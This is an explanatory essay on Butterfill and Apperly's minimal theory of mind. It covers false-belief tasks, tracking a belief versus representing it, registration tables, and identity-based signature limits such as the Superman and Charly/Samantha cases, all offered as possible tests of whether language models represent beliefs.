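# Signature limits and minimal theory of mind as tests of whether language models represent beliefs

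## What is the difference between tracking a belief and representing it?

Theory of mind is the ability to ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to people, and to use them to explain and predict what those people do. Psychologists have looked for it in children, adults, apes and birds since the late 1970s, and more recently in language models. For most of that time they have relied on the false-belief task, which asks what someone will do or think when their belief about a situation is out of date or mistaken. A correct answer alone does not show whether the subject worked out what the person believes or used a simpler method that usually gives the same answer but doesn't involve the idea of belief.

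### The false-belief task

In the best-known version, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room. While she is gone, Anne moves the toy to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the toy when she comes back. The answer is the basket, because she did not see the move and still thinks the toy is there. Psychologists call this a change-of-location task. It descends from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's puppet play about a boy called Maxi. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used Wimmer and Perner's method to compare autistic children with other children.

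The reason for testing with false beliefs goes back to a debate about chimpanzees. In 1978 the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Three philosophers, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, replied separately with much the same worry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) recounts. Suppose a chimpanzee and its rival both know where a banana is. The chimpanzee can then predict the rival's next move from its own knowledge of the banana, without thinking about the rival's mind. To rule this out, an experimenter needs a case in which the rival's view of the world differs from the chimpanzee's. The test therefore uses belief rather than knowledge, because only a belief can be false.

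Sally's story has this structure. A child who consults only her own knowledge will answer "the box". A child who answers "the basket" must, it seemed, be keeping a separate account of how things are according to Sally, which looks like having the concept of belief. The results with children made this reading more attractive. Most 3-year-olds say the box, and many 4-year-olds say the basket. According to Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, children who have got this far go on to succeed across many topics and formats of the task. This is what one would expect if they had acquired a general idea rather than a trick for stories about toys.

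*Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) starts from the finding that children who have mastered the false-belief task begin to fail the control version, in which the character's belief is true and the answer should be obvious. One explanation is that these children do not yet reason about beliefs and instead apply a rule that someone who can see what is going on will succeed and someone who can't will fail. With only two containers, expecting Sally to get it wrong is enough to pick out the basket. The same child may expect Sally to get it wrong even when she watched the move, perhaps because she can't see into the box when she has to choose. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026) restates the reply from defenders of the older reading, that the children do have the concept of belief but are confused by a question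 with such an obvious answer. Whichever explanation is right, the rule would be enough to pass Sally's test without any concept of belief.

### Tracking without representing

*How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly 2013) uses an example about food to explain how someone could respond correctly to a belief without thinking of it as a belief. Sinéad doesn't know what a toxin is, but she treats foul-smelling food as dangerous. She won't eat it, offer it to her family, or bother to hide it from rivals. Rotten food is often toxic and often smells bad, so she tracks toxicity by representing odours, and her habits protect her from poisoning.

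To track a belief is to respond, by whatever means, in ways that depend on what someone believes. To represent a belief as such is to think of someone as having a belief, a state with a content that may be false and that presents things in a particular way. Sinéad and a toxicologist both track toxicity, but the toxicologist does so by representing it. The two may still behave identically over a whole week of dinners.

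Sinéad, who judges by smell whether food is poisonous, goes wrong with unusual food. A poison with no smell would fool her, and she might throw away a perfectly good cheese. Her errors follow from her method, so someone who knew only her errors could make a fair guess at the method. Butterfill and Apperly ask, roughly, whether something simpler accompanies belief in a limited but useful range of cases, as odour accompanies toxicity. Their candidate is registration, a relation between a person, an object and the place where the person last encountered it. If Sally last encountered her toy at the basket, someone tracking registration would expect her to go there.

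Butterfill and Apperly also describe a thief, Hannah, who steals only when she can't see anyone's eyes. This works because people whose eyes she can't see usually can't see her. She exploits a fact about other people's minds, but she may have no thoughts about seeing at all. Butterfill and Apperly call what Hannah has a "theory of mind ability" and define it by the benefits it brings, which depend on facts about other minds. They reserve "theory of mind cognition" for representing mental states as such. Much of the argument about infants and animals has come from treating evidence of the ability as evidence of the cognition.

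### Lois Lane and the content of beliefs

The most important clause in the definition of representing a belief as such is the one about presenting things in a particular way. Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a content that one can state in a that-clause. Lois may believe, hope or fear that it will rain, and the content is the same in each case but the attitude differs.

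The standard illustration of what is peculiar about such states comes from the Superman stories. Lois Lane works with a reporter called Clark Kent and admires a hero called Superman, and she has no idea that they are one man. Consider this inference:

- Lois believes that Superman can fly.
- Superman is Clark Kent.
- Therefore, Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

Both premises are true in the story, but the conclusion seems false. The same step is harmless in sentences that don't report anyone's state of mind. If Superman is strong, then Clark Kent is strong, whether or not anyone has noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives a further reason to resist the step with beliefs. Lois readily says that Clark Kent is not strong. If her belief that Superman is strong counted as a belief that Clark Kent is strong, she would believe a proposition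 and its negation, and we would have to call her irrational, when she merely doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman.

Gottlob Frege, the German logician who raised the puzzle in 1892, answered it by distinguishing what a person thinks about from how they think of it. Lois thinks of one man in two ways. A person can believe something of a thing under one name or appearance but not under another, a feature of beliefs called aspectuality. The matching feature of belief reports is referential opacity, which means that swapping two names for the same thing can turn a true report into a false one.

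Philosophers in the tradition of Bertrand Russell deny that the swap produces a falsehood. They hold that Lois does believe that Clark Kent can fly, and that the sentence only sounds wrong because it suggests that she would put it that way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* avoids the term "opacity", which goes back to W. V. Quine, on the grounds that it favours one theory, and speaks instead of apparent failures of substitution. This disagreement makes little difference to predicting what Lois will do. On either view, she'll wait on the roof for Superman and ignore the man at the next desk, and explaining why requires taking account of how she thinks of him.

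The Sally-Anne task doesn't test whether a system represents how someone thinks of an object. Sally's toy has one name and one appearance, so only one way of thinking of it matters. A record of what each person last encountered, and where, is enough to predict where Sally will look, but it can't capture the difference between thinking of someone as Superman and thinking of him as Clark Kent.

### The puzzle behind the two-systems view

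Butterfill and Apperly developed their simpler method to make sense of experimental results that seemed to contradict each other. Their earlier paper, *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (Apperly and Butterfill, 2009), makes the case for this approach.

One conflict concerns the age at which children seem to understand false beliefs. In an experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, 15-month-old infants watched an actor see a slice of watermelon go into a green box. The slice then moved to a yellow box while the actor's view was blocked. When she later reached into the yellow box, infants looked longer than when she reached into the green one. Psychologists commonly take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected her to act on her outdated belief. When the actor had seen the slice move, the pattern reversed. Three-year-olds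 can give conflicting responses within a single test. Told that someone moved Sam's cheese while he slept, they say Sam will look where the cheese now is. But when the experimenter wonders aloud where Sam will look, their eyes go to the place where Sam thinks it is.

The evidence that infants pass false-belief tasks has weakened since 2009. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* (2024) reports that many studies have failed to reproduce a well-known result in which 2-year-olds looked ahead to the spot where a mistaken person would search. It also reports that some researchers now advise against using the method with infants at all.

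The other conflict is between findings about adults. A process is automatic, roughly, if it runs whether or not it helps with what the person is trying to do. Ágnes Kovács and colleagues asked adults to say where a ball was, and found them slower when an onlooker had a false belief about the ball, even though the onlooker was irrelevant to the task. This suggests that the adults tracked the belief automatically. But Elisa Back and Apperly found that adults take longer to answer an unexpected question about someone's belief than a matched question about reality, which suggests that they had not already worked the belief out. Other experimenters have found that reasoning about beliefs uses attention and working memory. This is to be expected, because beliefs can be about almost anything, including other beliefs, and they combine with each other and with desires in ways that nobody has reduced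 to rules.

Researchers have responded in three ways. Defenders of early competence hold that infants already have the concept of belief, and that 3-year-olds fail the verbal test because it also requires them to choose between two answers and hold back what they know. This fits the infant data, but it fits less well with the evidence that success on verbal tests takes years to develop and goes along with progress in language and self-control. Low and colleagues point out that children in some cultures learn to hold back a response earlier than in others but don't pass correspondingly earlier, which counts against the idea that these abilities are needed only to get through the test. Early-competence theorists also argue that, in one experiment with adults, the questions about belief came after a longer delay than the questions about reality, so people may have been slow to recall a belief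 they had already inferred.

Defenders of late competence hold that children acquire the concept of belief at about four and that infants rely on something else, such as a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. No experiment can exclude every such rule, since a theorist can always devise one to fit the results afterwards. Butterfill and Apperly doubt that rules about behaviour alone explain success across the full range of tasks, given what psychologists know about how people interpret behaviour. Defenders of early and late competence each say their explanation is simpler, which Apperly and Butterfill take as a sign that simplicity won't decide the matter.

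On the two-systems view, humans have a fast, limited system for tracking beliefs, which is present from infancy and perhaps shared with some animals, and a slower, more flexible system that develops over childhood and represents beliefs as such. Infants succeed on tasks that the fast system can handle. Adults keep both systems, so their reasoning about beliefs looks automatic or effortful depending on which one a task requires.

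This proposal was modeled on research on number, where a similar conflict had already arisen. A 14-month-old who sees two objects go into a box tends to reach in twice, and one who sees three tends to reach in three times, but one who sees four tends to reach in only once. Nothing about the number four itself could explain this. Adults who have to judge quickly, or who are prevented from counting, also judge exactly only up to three or four items. Psychologists therefore infer that infants and hurried adults share a mechanism with a fixed capacity, separate from counting. Apperly and Butterfill call such a boundary a signature limit. One way of solving a task must produce errors there and its rivals need not, so the errors help to identify the method. For belief, they expect the fast system to make errors in cases like Lois Lane's.

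Butterfill and Apperly claim that humans have two systems. Separately, they claim that a record simpler than belief can let a subject pass many false-belief tasks and will fail in a predictable way. Even if humans have only one system, the simpler record would still be a possible method, and who or what uses it would remain an open question. They say explicitly in 2013 that they are asking what someone could represent, which leaves open what anyone actually represents.

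### Two questions about a language model

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It can answer questions, including questions about Sally, by producing one piece after another. Developers usually train it further to make its answers helpful to users.

Nobody knows in advance whether such a program is more like Sinéad or the toxicologist. There is some reason for caution, because much simpler artificial neural networks, trained by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues in 2018, passed a nonverbal version of the false-belief task. *Animal Social Cognition* cites that result as a reason to doubt that passing requires a concept of belief.

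Whether a language model has beliefs is a different question from whether it represents other people's beliefs as such when it predicts where Sally will look. Showing that a model has beliefs would not show that it represents Sally's. An infant may well believe that the melon is in the yellow box without having any idea that people have beliefs, and on the late-competence view no child under about four has that idea. The reverse inference, from representing Sally's beliefs to having beliefs, looks more promising, because representing Sally as believing something seems to be a way of believing something about her. Whether it has to be depends on what one thinks a belief is, and the false-belief task was not designed to answer that.

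## How can someone predict action from a false belief without the idea of belief?

Butterfill and Apperly begin with an imaginary person, Lucky, who can represent only how other people move. They then extend her abilities by adding four principles about agents and objects, one at a time, until she can pass a false-belief task. All four principles are false as generalizations about people, but Lucky only needs them to hold often enough to be useful, just as Sinéad only needs dangerous food to smell bad often enough to keep her from poison.

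### Goals

The first principle is that bodily movements form units directed at goals. When Sally crosses a room, bends down and lifts a lid, Lucky treats this as one action with the goal of getting the toy. A goal here is an outcome, not something in Sally's mind. Lucky can't start from Sally's intention to get the toy, because an intention is a propositional attitude, and this account is meant to do without those.

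An outcome is the goal of some movements if they occur in order to bring it about. On the simplest reading, this means that actions of the same type have brought about that outcome before, which is partly why this one is happening. Butterfill and Apperly don't claim that this is the right account of action. Lucky can match actions to outcomes without knowing what a goal really is, just as someone with a mistaken theory of kinship can still know who is related to whom in her village.

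Their paper says little about how the observer does the matching. Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, suggest that the observer's own system for planning movements could do it. When someone watches a person reach for a cup, this system plans a similar reach and predicts how the movement will unfold. If the predictions are wrong, the observer's guess about the goal weakens. They offer this as a conjecture that fits research on how people watch actions, and the rest of the theory doesn't depend on it.

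### Encountering

An agent's field at a given time is a set of objects that depends on distance, lighting, the agent's posture and orientation, and, in some species, where the eyes point. An object behind an opaque barrier is not in the field unless it was recently moving in the open, so a ball that has just rolled behind a screen still counts. An agent encounters an object if it is in her field. The second principle is that an agent cannot perform an action whose goal involves a particular object unless she has encountered that object.

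Encountering stands in for perceiving because the two mostly occur together. But Lucky has no idea of how things look to someone, of the difference between seeing and hearing, or of illusion, and she doesn't connect encountering with having reasons or gaining knowledge. If someone sees a straight stick that looks bent in water, Lucky notes only that the person encounters the stick.

Western scrub-jays, birds of the crow family, hide food and steal what others have hidden. When a competitor is watching, they prefer hiding places that are far away, dark or out of its view, but they don't take these precautions in front of a partner. Some researchers have credited them with working out what another bird can see. A jay would behave the same way if it only acted as though a competitor must encounter food before it can steal it.

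### Registration

Under the basic rule, an agent registers an object at a location if and only if she most recently encountered it there. A registration is correct when the object is at that location. The third principle is that an agent must correctly register an object to succeed in an action directed at it.

Lucky can use this to predict that a rival will fail if his registration is incorrect. If a rival succeeds, she can infer that his registration was correct, even if she never saw him encounter the object. She can also protect her food from someone who has already seen it by moving it after he leaves.

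Scrub-jays do something like this. In one experiment they hid some food while one competitor watched and the rest while another watched. When they could later recover food with the first competitor present, they dug up and moved what that bird had seen them hide and left the other food alone. One-year-old infants may rely on the same principle when they point out a misplaced object to an adult who needs it. They may understand that the adult has to register the object correctly, and that pointing can bring this about, without thinking about what the adult knows.

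The clearest illustration is an experiment on chimpanzees that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2001. A low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking animal could always see where the food was and whether the dominant was watching. In the "uninformed" condition, the dominant could not see an experimenter hide the food. In the "misinformed" condition, the dominant saw the food hidden in one place but did not see it moved to another. In both conditions, the low-ranking animal went for the food more often than when the dominant had seen everything.

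The encounter principle is enough to explain the uninformed condition, because the dominant has never encountered the food and so can't act to get it. It doesn't explain the misinformed condition, where the dominant has encountered the food but lacks a correct registration of it. There, the low-ranking animal has to treat correct registration as necessary for success, which would also explain the uninformed condition. Neither condition requires it to predict where the dominant will go instead. An animal that knew only that its rival would miss the food could behave the same way, so the result doesn't show that chimpanzees predict actions from false beliefs.

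### Acting on a false registration

The last of the four principles is that an agent whose goal involves a particular object will act as if the object were where she registers it. This makes registration a cause of action as well as a condition of its success. Someone can therefore use registration in place of belief to predict what an agent will do, even when the agent's belief is false. The infants in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment could have done this.

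Sally's story seems to need this principle too, but the usual test hardly shows it, because with two containers you can predict her choice just by expecting her to fail. With a third container, someone who expects only failure can't choose between the two empty ones, but Lucky still says the basket. Lucky also passes the control version that older children fail. If Sally watched the move, Lucky expects her to go to the box, whether or not she can see inside it when she chooses.

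The whole theory can be written as a short procedure. Lucky keeps a table that lists one location for each pair of agent and object.

1. **Update.** Whenever an object is in an agent's field, write its location in that agent's entry, replacing what was there. If the object moves outside her field, leave the entry alone. If she succeeds in getting the object, write the place where she got it.
2. **Look up.** When the agent acts with a goal that involves the object, find her entry for it.
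3. **Predict.** If there is no entry, expect no action directed at that object. If there is one, expect her to go to that location, and to succeed only if the object is there.

Here is the procedure applied to Sally and Anne:

| Event | Where the toy is | Sally's entry | Anne's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the toy in the basket, and Anne watches | basket | basket | basket |
| Sally leaves | basket | basket | basket |
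| Anne moves the toy | box | basket | box |
| Sally comes back for the toy | box | basket | box |

Lucky looks up Sally's entry, predicts that Sally will go to the basket, and expects her to fail to find the toy. Lucky can do this without thinking that Sally believes the toy is in the basket. A computer program could easily store entries like these, which is one reason to look for them inside a language model.

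The table can't capture much of what people believe. It has no place for beliefs about things that don't exist, so Lucky can't make sense of a man hunting for a ghost, or for beliefs about beliefs, such as Anne's belief that Sally thinks the toy is in the basket. Beliefs also combine in ways that registrations don't. For example, if Sally hears that someone has emptied the basket, she will probably conclude that the toy has gone. Lucky doesn't understand that a person ought to give up a belief when the evidence is against it. Because an entry concerns the object itself and not how Sally thinks of it, the method fails when she is mistaken about an object's identity.

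Butterfill and Apperly allow some additions. An entry could hold another property besides location, and a jay's entries might be about kinds of food instead of particular worms. The 2016 paper considers a harder problem, in which Ayesha wants some chocolate that is behind a green screen but wrongly thinks it is behind a red one. When she reaches behind the red screen, an observer who ignores her mistake won't recognise that she is reaching for the chocolate. The observer therefore needs Ayesha's registration to identify her goal, but the procedure takes the goal as given. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that the observer's planning system could work with the surroundings as Ayesha registers them, much as people can imagine moving through a room they aren't in. They claim only that this conjecture is coherent.

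In the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, held on the philosophy blog Brains in 2013, the philosopher John Michael pointed out that infants sometimes seem to expect an adult to act on information she got without encountering the object, for instance because someone told her that it had moved. Butterfill replied that all the principles together define registration, and that where they conflict, Lucky follows the later one. An agent can therefore register an object somewhere without having encountered it there. This lets the theory cover more of the infant results, but it makes it less clear where entries come from, and Michael asked what constraints remained. The clearest constraints are limits on what an entry can contain.

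### What is computed and how

The psychologist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from how it does so. Two calculators can both multiply while using different methods and parts. Butterfill and Apperly offer their theory as an account of what is computed. They doubt that people who use its principles have them written out in their heads, and Lucky's table is only one of many ways to get the same predictions. In the symposium, Butterfill compared the theory to a route, which one can draw on a map or describe in words. The characteristic errors come from what the theory leaves out, so they should appear in any system that relies only on the theory, whatever form its records take.

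The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"*, objects that Butterfill and Apperly can't so easily set aside the question of how minds are built, because their two-systems view is a claim about that and competes with the early-competence view. Butterfill answered that experimenters can tell the two views apart by giving people pairs of tasks that are otherwise equally difficult, only one of which involves belief. A child who fails only the belief task isn't failing just for lack of attention.

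Apperly said in the same discussion that he would like to see people build the theory into a program, because this forces them to commit to details. As far as he knew, nobody had seriously implemented full reasoning about beliefs and desires. He blamed the frame problem, the difficulty in artificial intelligence of working out which facts are relevant when almost any fact might be. Registrations should be easier to implement because they are simpler and don't interact in arbitrary ways. He admitted that the theory doesn't yet spell out all the simplifications a programmer would need.

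### Is it a theory of mind?

The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli explain animals' social skills by rules about behaviour, and the dispute over registration is largely about whether it adds anything to such rules. Penn and colleagues proposed that the jays that moved their food were following a rule to hide it somewhere other than where the competitor had been present. The philosopher Shannon Spaulding, in *Commentary on “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind”*, argues that someone who favours behaviour rules could accept all four principles. "People look for objects where they last left them" is a typical behaviour rule. Like registration, it relates an agent, an object and a location.

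The 2013 paper explains this by treating registration as an intervening variable, a state that links what happens to an agent to what she does. The psychologist Andrew Whiten had used this idea to say when clever responses to behaviour become mind-reading. Suppose a rival could find out where some food is in ten ways, and could then do ten things about it. An animal with a separate rule for each combination needs a hundred rules. An animal that links every way of finding out to one state, and that state to every action, needs only twenty links. Registration links encounters to actions in the same way. Like belief, it also has a correctness condition, because it can fail to match the facts.

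Zawidzki doubts that registration has to be a state inside the agent. Lucky treats a goal as a relation between an action and an outcome that hasn't happened yet, without placing the goal in the agent's head. An incorrect registration could likewise be a relation between the agent and a situation that doesn't exist. Zawidzki prefers a third category, between a theory of how bodies move and a theory of what goes on inside them, in which someone groups actions together because they aim at the same outcome or give the agent access to the same facts.

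Butterfill conceded two points in the discussion. He agreed that being an intervening variable isn't enough to make something mental. When a rival has eaten bad fruit, for example, the fruit in its stomach links the eating to a change in its behaviour, but the fruit isn't a state of mind. He also agreed that the paper was wrong to deny outright that registrations are representations, since having a correctness condition may be all that being a representation requires. Butterfill and Apperly now argue that registration resembles belief in the respects that matter to psychologists, and they take no position on exactly where the mental begins.

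These concessions affect what registrations are called more than they affect the predictions. Even if registrations count as representations, they still don't include any particular way of thinking of the object, and the expected errors follow from that. Spaulding's objection is harder to dismiss as a dispute about labels when it concerns evidence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that any animal that tracks registrations must do so through visible signs, such as where another animal is facing, and asked what shows that it represents the registration and not just the signs. He thought the answer depends on what it takes for one thing to represent another, which philosophers haven't settled. Butterfill accepted that he hadn't fully seen this before.

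### Tests against behaviour rules

Correct predictions alone can't show that a subject isn't just using behaviour rules. Someone who knew a person's entire history of behaviour, and every regularity in it, could predict what that person would do next without any idea of minds. Butterfill and Apperly therefore propose asking for explanations. After Maxi has looked in the wrong place, the experimenter asks why he looked there. A subject who answers that Maxi thought the object was there, or who mentions where Maxi last saw it, has at least a minimal theory of mind. This test doesn't work with infants or birds, because they can't answer, and it gives weaker evidence about a subject who may have picked up "because he thought so" as a stock reply.

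Another test is whether someone else's perspective interferes with a person's own judgement. Dana Samson, Apperly and colleagues showed adults a picture of a room with discs on the walls and a human figure in it, and asked how many discs they could see. The adults were slower and made more mistakes when the figure could see a different number, although the figure was irrelevant to the task. In the study by Kovács and colleagues, 7-month-old infants looked for less time at an object that unexpectedly appeared from behind a screen if an onlooker had wrongly expected it to be there. It isn't obvious why a mere rule about behaviour would interfere with someone's judgement of what is in front of them.

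Buckner suggested that the interference may arise simply because the figure's gaze draws attention to one side of the room, and believers in behaviour rules already assume that animals follow gaze. Apperly replied that when the figure and the participant saw the same number of discs, people answered fastest if asked what the figure saw, although the picture was identical. He and Andrew Surtees had also replaced the figure with an upright stick, yellow on one side, and found no such interference when they asked people in some trials to count the discs on the yellow side. These results make it less likely that attention explains all of his findings, but he conceded that the interpretation wasn't settled. The test also can't distinguish a minimal theory of mind from a full one, because both could cause interference.

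Buckner found more promise in an experiment with scrub-jays by Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton. Some of the birds had stolen food from others, and some had not. All of them hid food both in private and in front of an observer. When they were later alone, the birds that had stolen before moved the food that the observer had seen them hide and left the rest, while the birds that had never stolen moved little. The birds that had stolen seem to have used that experience to anticipate theft by others, even though being robbed looks very different from robbing. Buckner proposes extending this work by testing whether an animal can keep learning new signs that another animal has information, since no fixed list of signs would explain that ability.

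## Why do beliefs about identity defeat this simpler method?

Lucky's table records an agent, an object and a location, but not how the agent thinks of the object. This omission matters only when someone is mistaken about identity, that is, about whether things are one and the same. For example, he may not realise that two people he has heard of are the same person, or that the ball in front of him is not the one he saw a moment ago.

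### Charly and Samantha

Butterfill and Apperly take their example from the 1996 film *The Long Kiss Goodnight*, in which a teacher called Samantha and an assassin called Charly are the same woman. Suppose that Mitch doesn't know this, and consider an argument about his beliefs:

- Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore.
- Charly is Samantha.
- Therefore, Mitch believes that Samantha is in Baltimore.

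The argument fails for the same reason as the one about Lois Lane and Superman. Now put registration in place of belief:

- Mitch registers Charly at Baltimore.
- Charly is Samantha.
- Therefore, Mitch registers Samantha at Baltimore.

This argument is valid because registration is a relation to the woman herself, like standing to the left of her. If Mitch is standing to the left of Charly, he is standing to the left of Samantha, whether or not anyone knows they are the same woman. In general, if a and b are the same thing, any relation Mitch has to a, he also has to b. Belief reports don't work this way, as Lois's case showed.

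Charly and Samantha are the same woman, so Lucky's entry for Mitch and Charly is also her entry for Mitch and Samantha. When Mitch sets out to find Samantha, Lucky looks up the entry, finds Baltimore and expects him to go there. But he may search everywhere else. Lucky can't explain this, because according to her table he already has a correct registration of the woman he is looking for.

The error depends on Lucky knowing that Charly is Samantha. If she also thought they were two women, she would keep two entries and predict Mitch's search correctly, because her mistake would match his. A good test therefore has to reveal the identity to the subject but not to the person the subject is watching.

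### Mistaking one thing for two

Butterfill and Apperly proposed an experiment for infants that does this. It uses a puppet with a hollowed face and body, which looks like one person (Charly) from one angle and another (Samantha) from a different angle. An infant and an adult sit on opposite sides of a table, and a screen between them hides each one's side from the other.

1. The puppet comes out from the infant's side of the screen, and the adult sees Charly.
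2. It goes back and turns round, so that the infant, but not the adult, sees that it has two appearances.
3. It comes out again, and this time the adult sees Samantha.
4. It leaves the stage. The infant can see that there is nothing left behind the screen, but the adult can't.

The adult then reaches around the screen. Someone who represents beliefs can understand that he saw Charly go behind the screen, never saw her come out, and so thinks she is still there. Lucky has a single entry for the adult and the puppet, which changes to "behind the screen" when the puppet goes back and to "off the stage" when the puppet leaves. Lucky has no reason to expect him to reach behind the screen, so his reach should surprise her.

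Infants might have other reasons to look at this scene for a long time, so Butterfill and Apperly compare it with a control condition in which the adult clearly knows that there is only one puppet. Someone who represents beliefs should find the reach more surprising in the control condition. Lucky should be equally surprised in both conditions, because her entry is the same.

### Mistaking two things for one

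People can also mistake two things for one. Butterfill and Apperly give the example of *The Big Lebowski*, in which thugs confuse two men with the same name. Their experiment for this case uses two balls that look exactly alike. The infant can see both at once, but the adult never does, and the balls' movements are timed so that he seems to be watching a single ball. Eventually he sees a ball come out from behind the screen and leave, which gives him reason to think nothing is left behind the screen. In the control condition, he clearly knows that there are two balls.

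Lucky has an entry for each ball, with one listed as gone and the other as behind the screen, so she can make sense of the adult reaching behind the screen. Someone who represents beliefs should be surprised by the reach, because the adult thinks that the only ball has left.

| Scene | The adult's reach, for someone who represents beliefs | The adult's reach, for Lucky |
|---|---|---|
| One puppet, adult thinks there are two | makes sense | surprising |
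| One puppet, adult knows there is one | surprising | surprising |
| Two balls, adult thinks there is one | surprising | makes sense |
| Two balls, adult knows there are two | makes sense | makes sense |

Lucky's responses don't depend on whether the adult is mistaken. An infant who ignores the adult's mind and is surprised whenever someone reaches for a thing that isn't there would respond the same way. We can therefore learn little about registration from failure on these tests unless the same subject succeeds when the false belief is about location.

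The ball experiment also shows another limit of registration. The adult's belief that there is nothing behind the screen is not about any particular ball. Philosophers call such beliefs quantified because they concern how many things of some sort there are, whether none, some, or all of a group. Mitch might similarly believe that somebody in Baltimore is following him without having anyone in mind. Butterfill and Apperly say that registration can't capture false beliefs like these. This is because every entry in the table has to be about a particular object.

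### What an error can show

Butterfill (2015), in *How Do Mindreaders Model Minds?*, compares ways of understanding minds with ways of understanding the physical world. A physicist putting up a garden fence will probably use a simpler model that is easier to apply than quantum mechanics. We can find out which model someone is using by looking at cases where the models make different predictions. Besides mistakes about identity and quantified beliefs, the lecture slides *Signature Limits* list two more candidates for signature limits of minimal theory of mind: pictures that look like a duck to one person and a rabbit to another, and things that split or merge.

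Suppose that, on one theory, the adult will reach behind the screen, and on another he won't. If an infant's response comes from a process that uses one of these theories, the infant should respond as though that theory's prediction were true. The response could be a look, a word or an attempt to help. Butterfill and Apperly draw two rules from this:

- If a subject can track false beliefs about identity, the subject is not relying on registration alone.
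- If a subject can track false beliefs about properties such as location but not about identity, the subject is not using the concept of belief.

Repeated success is stronger evidence than failure. Lucky can pass a well-designed identity test only by chance, so repeated success rules out her method. But people who have the concept of belief can fail for many reasons, such as losing track of the puppet or misunderstanding the question. Suppose that Lucky always fails a certain test and that people with the concept of belief fail it 40% of the time. Lucky is then two and a half times as likely to fail as they are. If we thought beforehand that a subject was equally likely to use Lucky's method or to have the concept of belief, one failure should make us about 71% confident that the subject uses Lucky's method.

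Success on a test of beliefs about identity rules out registration alone, but the subject might be using some other simple method that nobody has considered. Butterfill and Apperly treat success as evidence for the full concept of belief, which is reasonable only to the extent that experimenters have excluded the alternatives.

The matched tasks that Butterfill recommended to Zawidzki in the Brains symposium help rule out failures caused by poor memory or a misunderstood question. In one set of studies by Alison Gopnik and colleagues, children could answer questions worded identically to the false-belief question in equally complex tasks.

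Butterfill added that people can fail to track a belief because they have a poor grasp of its subject matter. If children have no idea of market value, we learn nothing from their failure to track beliefs about it. Likewise, a test of beliefs about identity is informative only if the subject understands identity. Butterfill cited evidence that 14-month-olds understand it well enough. He thought this made his proposal testable and worth taking seriously, but he didn't claim the evidence was decisive.

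Butterfill and Apperly later suggested looking for a limit that stays the same as children develop. Their example again comes from number. Infants who can keep track of up to three objects learn to use this ability in increasingly complicated ways. They will crawl towards whichever of two boxes holds more food in total, even when the pieces differ in size, but only if neither box holds more than three pieces. The limit stays at three even though their planning has improved. Similarly, if children keep making the same mistakes about identity while they get better at pointing things out to people and helping them, it becomes harder to blame the mistakes on poor memory or planning.

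The choice of measure also matters. If adults respond more slowly when someone in the scene has a false belief, they have registered some difference between the cases, but this doesn't show what they expected the person to do. To find a signature limit, an experimenter has to know which prediction the subject made, and small differences in speed may not reveal this. The experimenter also has to know that the response comes from the process in question. *Signature Limits* warns that, among the usual measures, only looking time has evidence linking it to automatic processes in false-belief tasks, and only sometimes.

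A failure is also evidence about the method someone used on a particular occasion, not about every method they have. The physicist with the fence still knows quantum mechanics. It is therefore hard to define whole mental systems by their errors. Thompson (2014), in *Signature Limits in Mindreading Systems*, argues that two-systems theories struggle to do so, especially with infants.

### The two penguins

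Some tests that seem to be about identity can be solved without thinking about identity. In *Which Penguin Is This?*, Scott and Baillargeon (2009) tested whether 18-month-olds can attribute false beliefs about an object's identity. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman had argued that we credit 4-year-olds with understanding false belief only because they succeed in a variety of situations. Scott and Baillargeon wanted to show that infants do too.

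In one study, infants saw two toy penguins. One came apart into two pieces and could hold a key, and the other was a single piece. When assembled, the two-piece penguin looked just like the one-piece penguin. Infants first watched scenes from which an adult could learn that there was always one penguin of each type, and that the two-piece penguin started out in pieces. In the crucial scene, the two-piece penguin was in view, already assembled, and the one-piece penguin was under a cover. Infants seemed to expect the adult to mistake the visible penguin for the one-piece penguin and to conclude that the two-piece penguin was under the cover.

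Butterfill and Apperly object that the infants needed only to attribute to the adult the reasoning that this is a one-piece penguin, there is always a two-piece penguin, and so there is a two-piece penguin under the cover. The adult is wrong about what type of penguin she is looking at, but she doesn't need any view about which individual penguin it is. Her reasoning would be just as good if the experimenters had replaced both toys with new ones of the same types before the last scene. With the puppet, by contrast, the adult's mistake is that he takes one individual for two.

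This objection shows that the infants may not have attributed a belief about identity, but not that Lucky's original table would have been enough. The conclusion that there is a two-piece penguin under the cover is a quantified belief, which registration is not supposed to capture. So a defender of minimal theory of mind needs to credit infants with more than entries about the locations of particular objects.

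### Would richer entries help?

The additions that Butterfill and Apperly allow, entries for properties other than location and entries for types of thing, might provide this.

Recording other properties does not solve the problem with identity. Each entry is still about the woman herself, so if Mitch registers Charly as dangerous, he also registers Samantha as dangerous, and Lucky will expect him to be afraid of the teacher.

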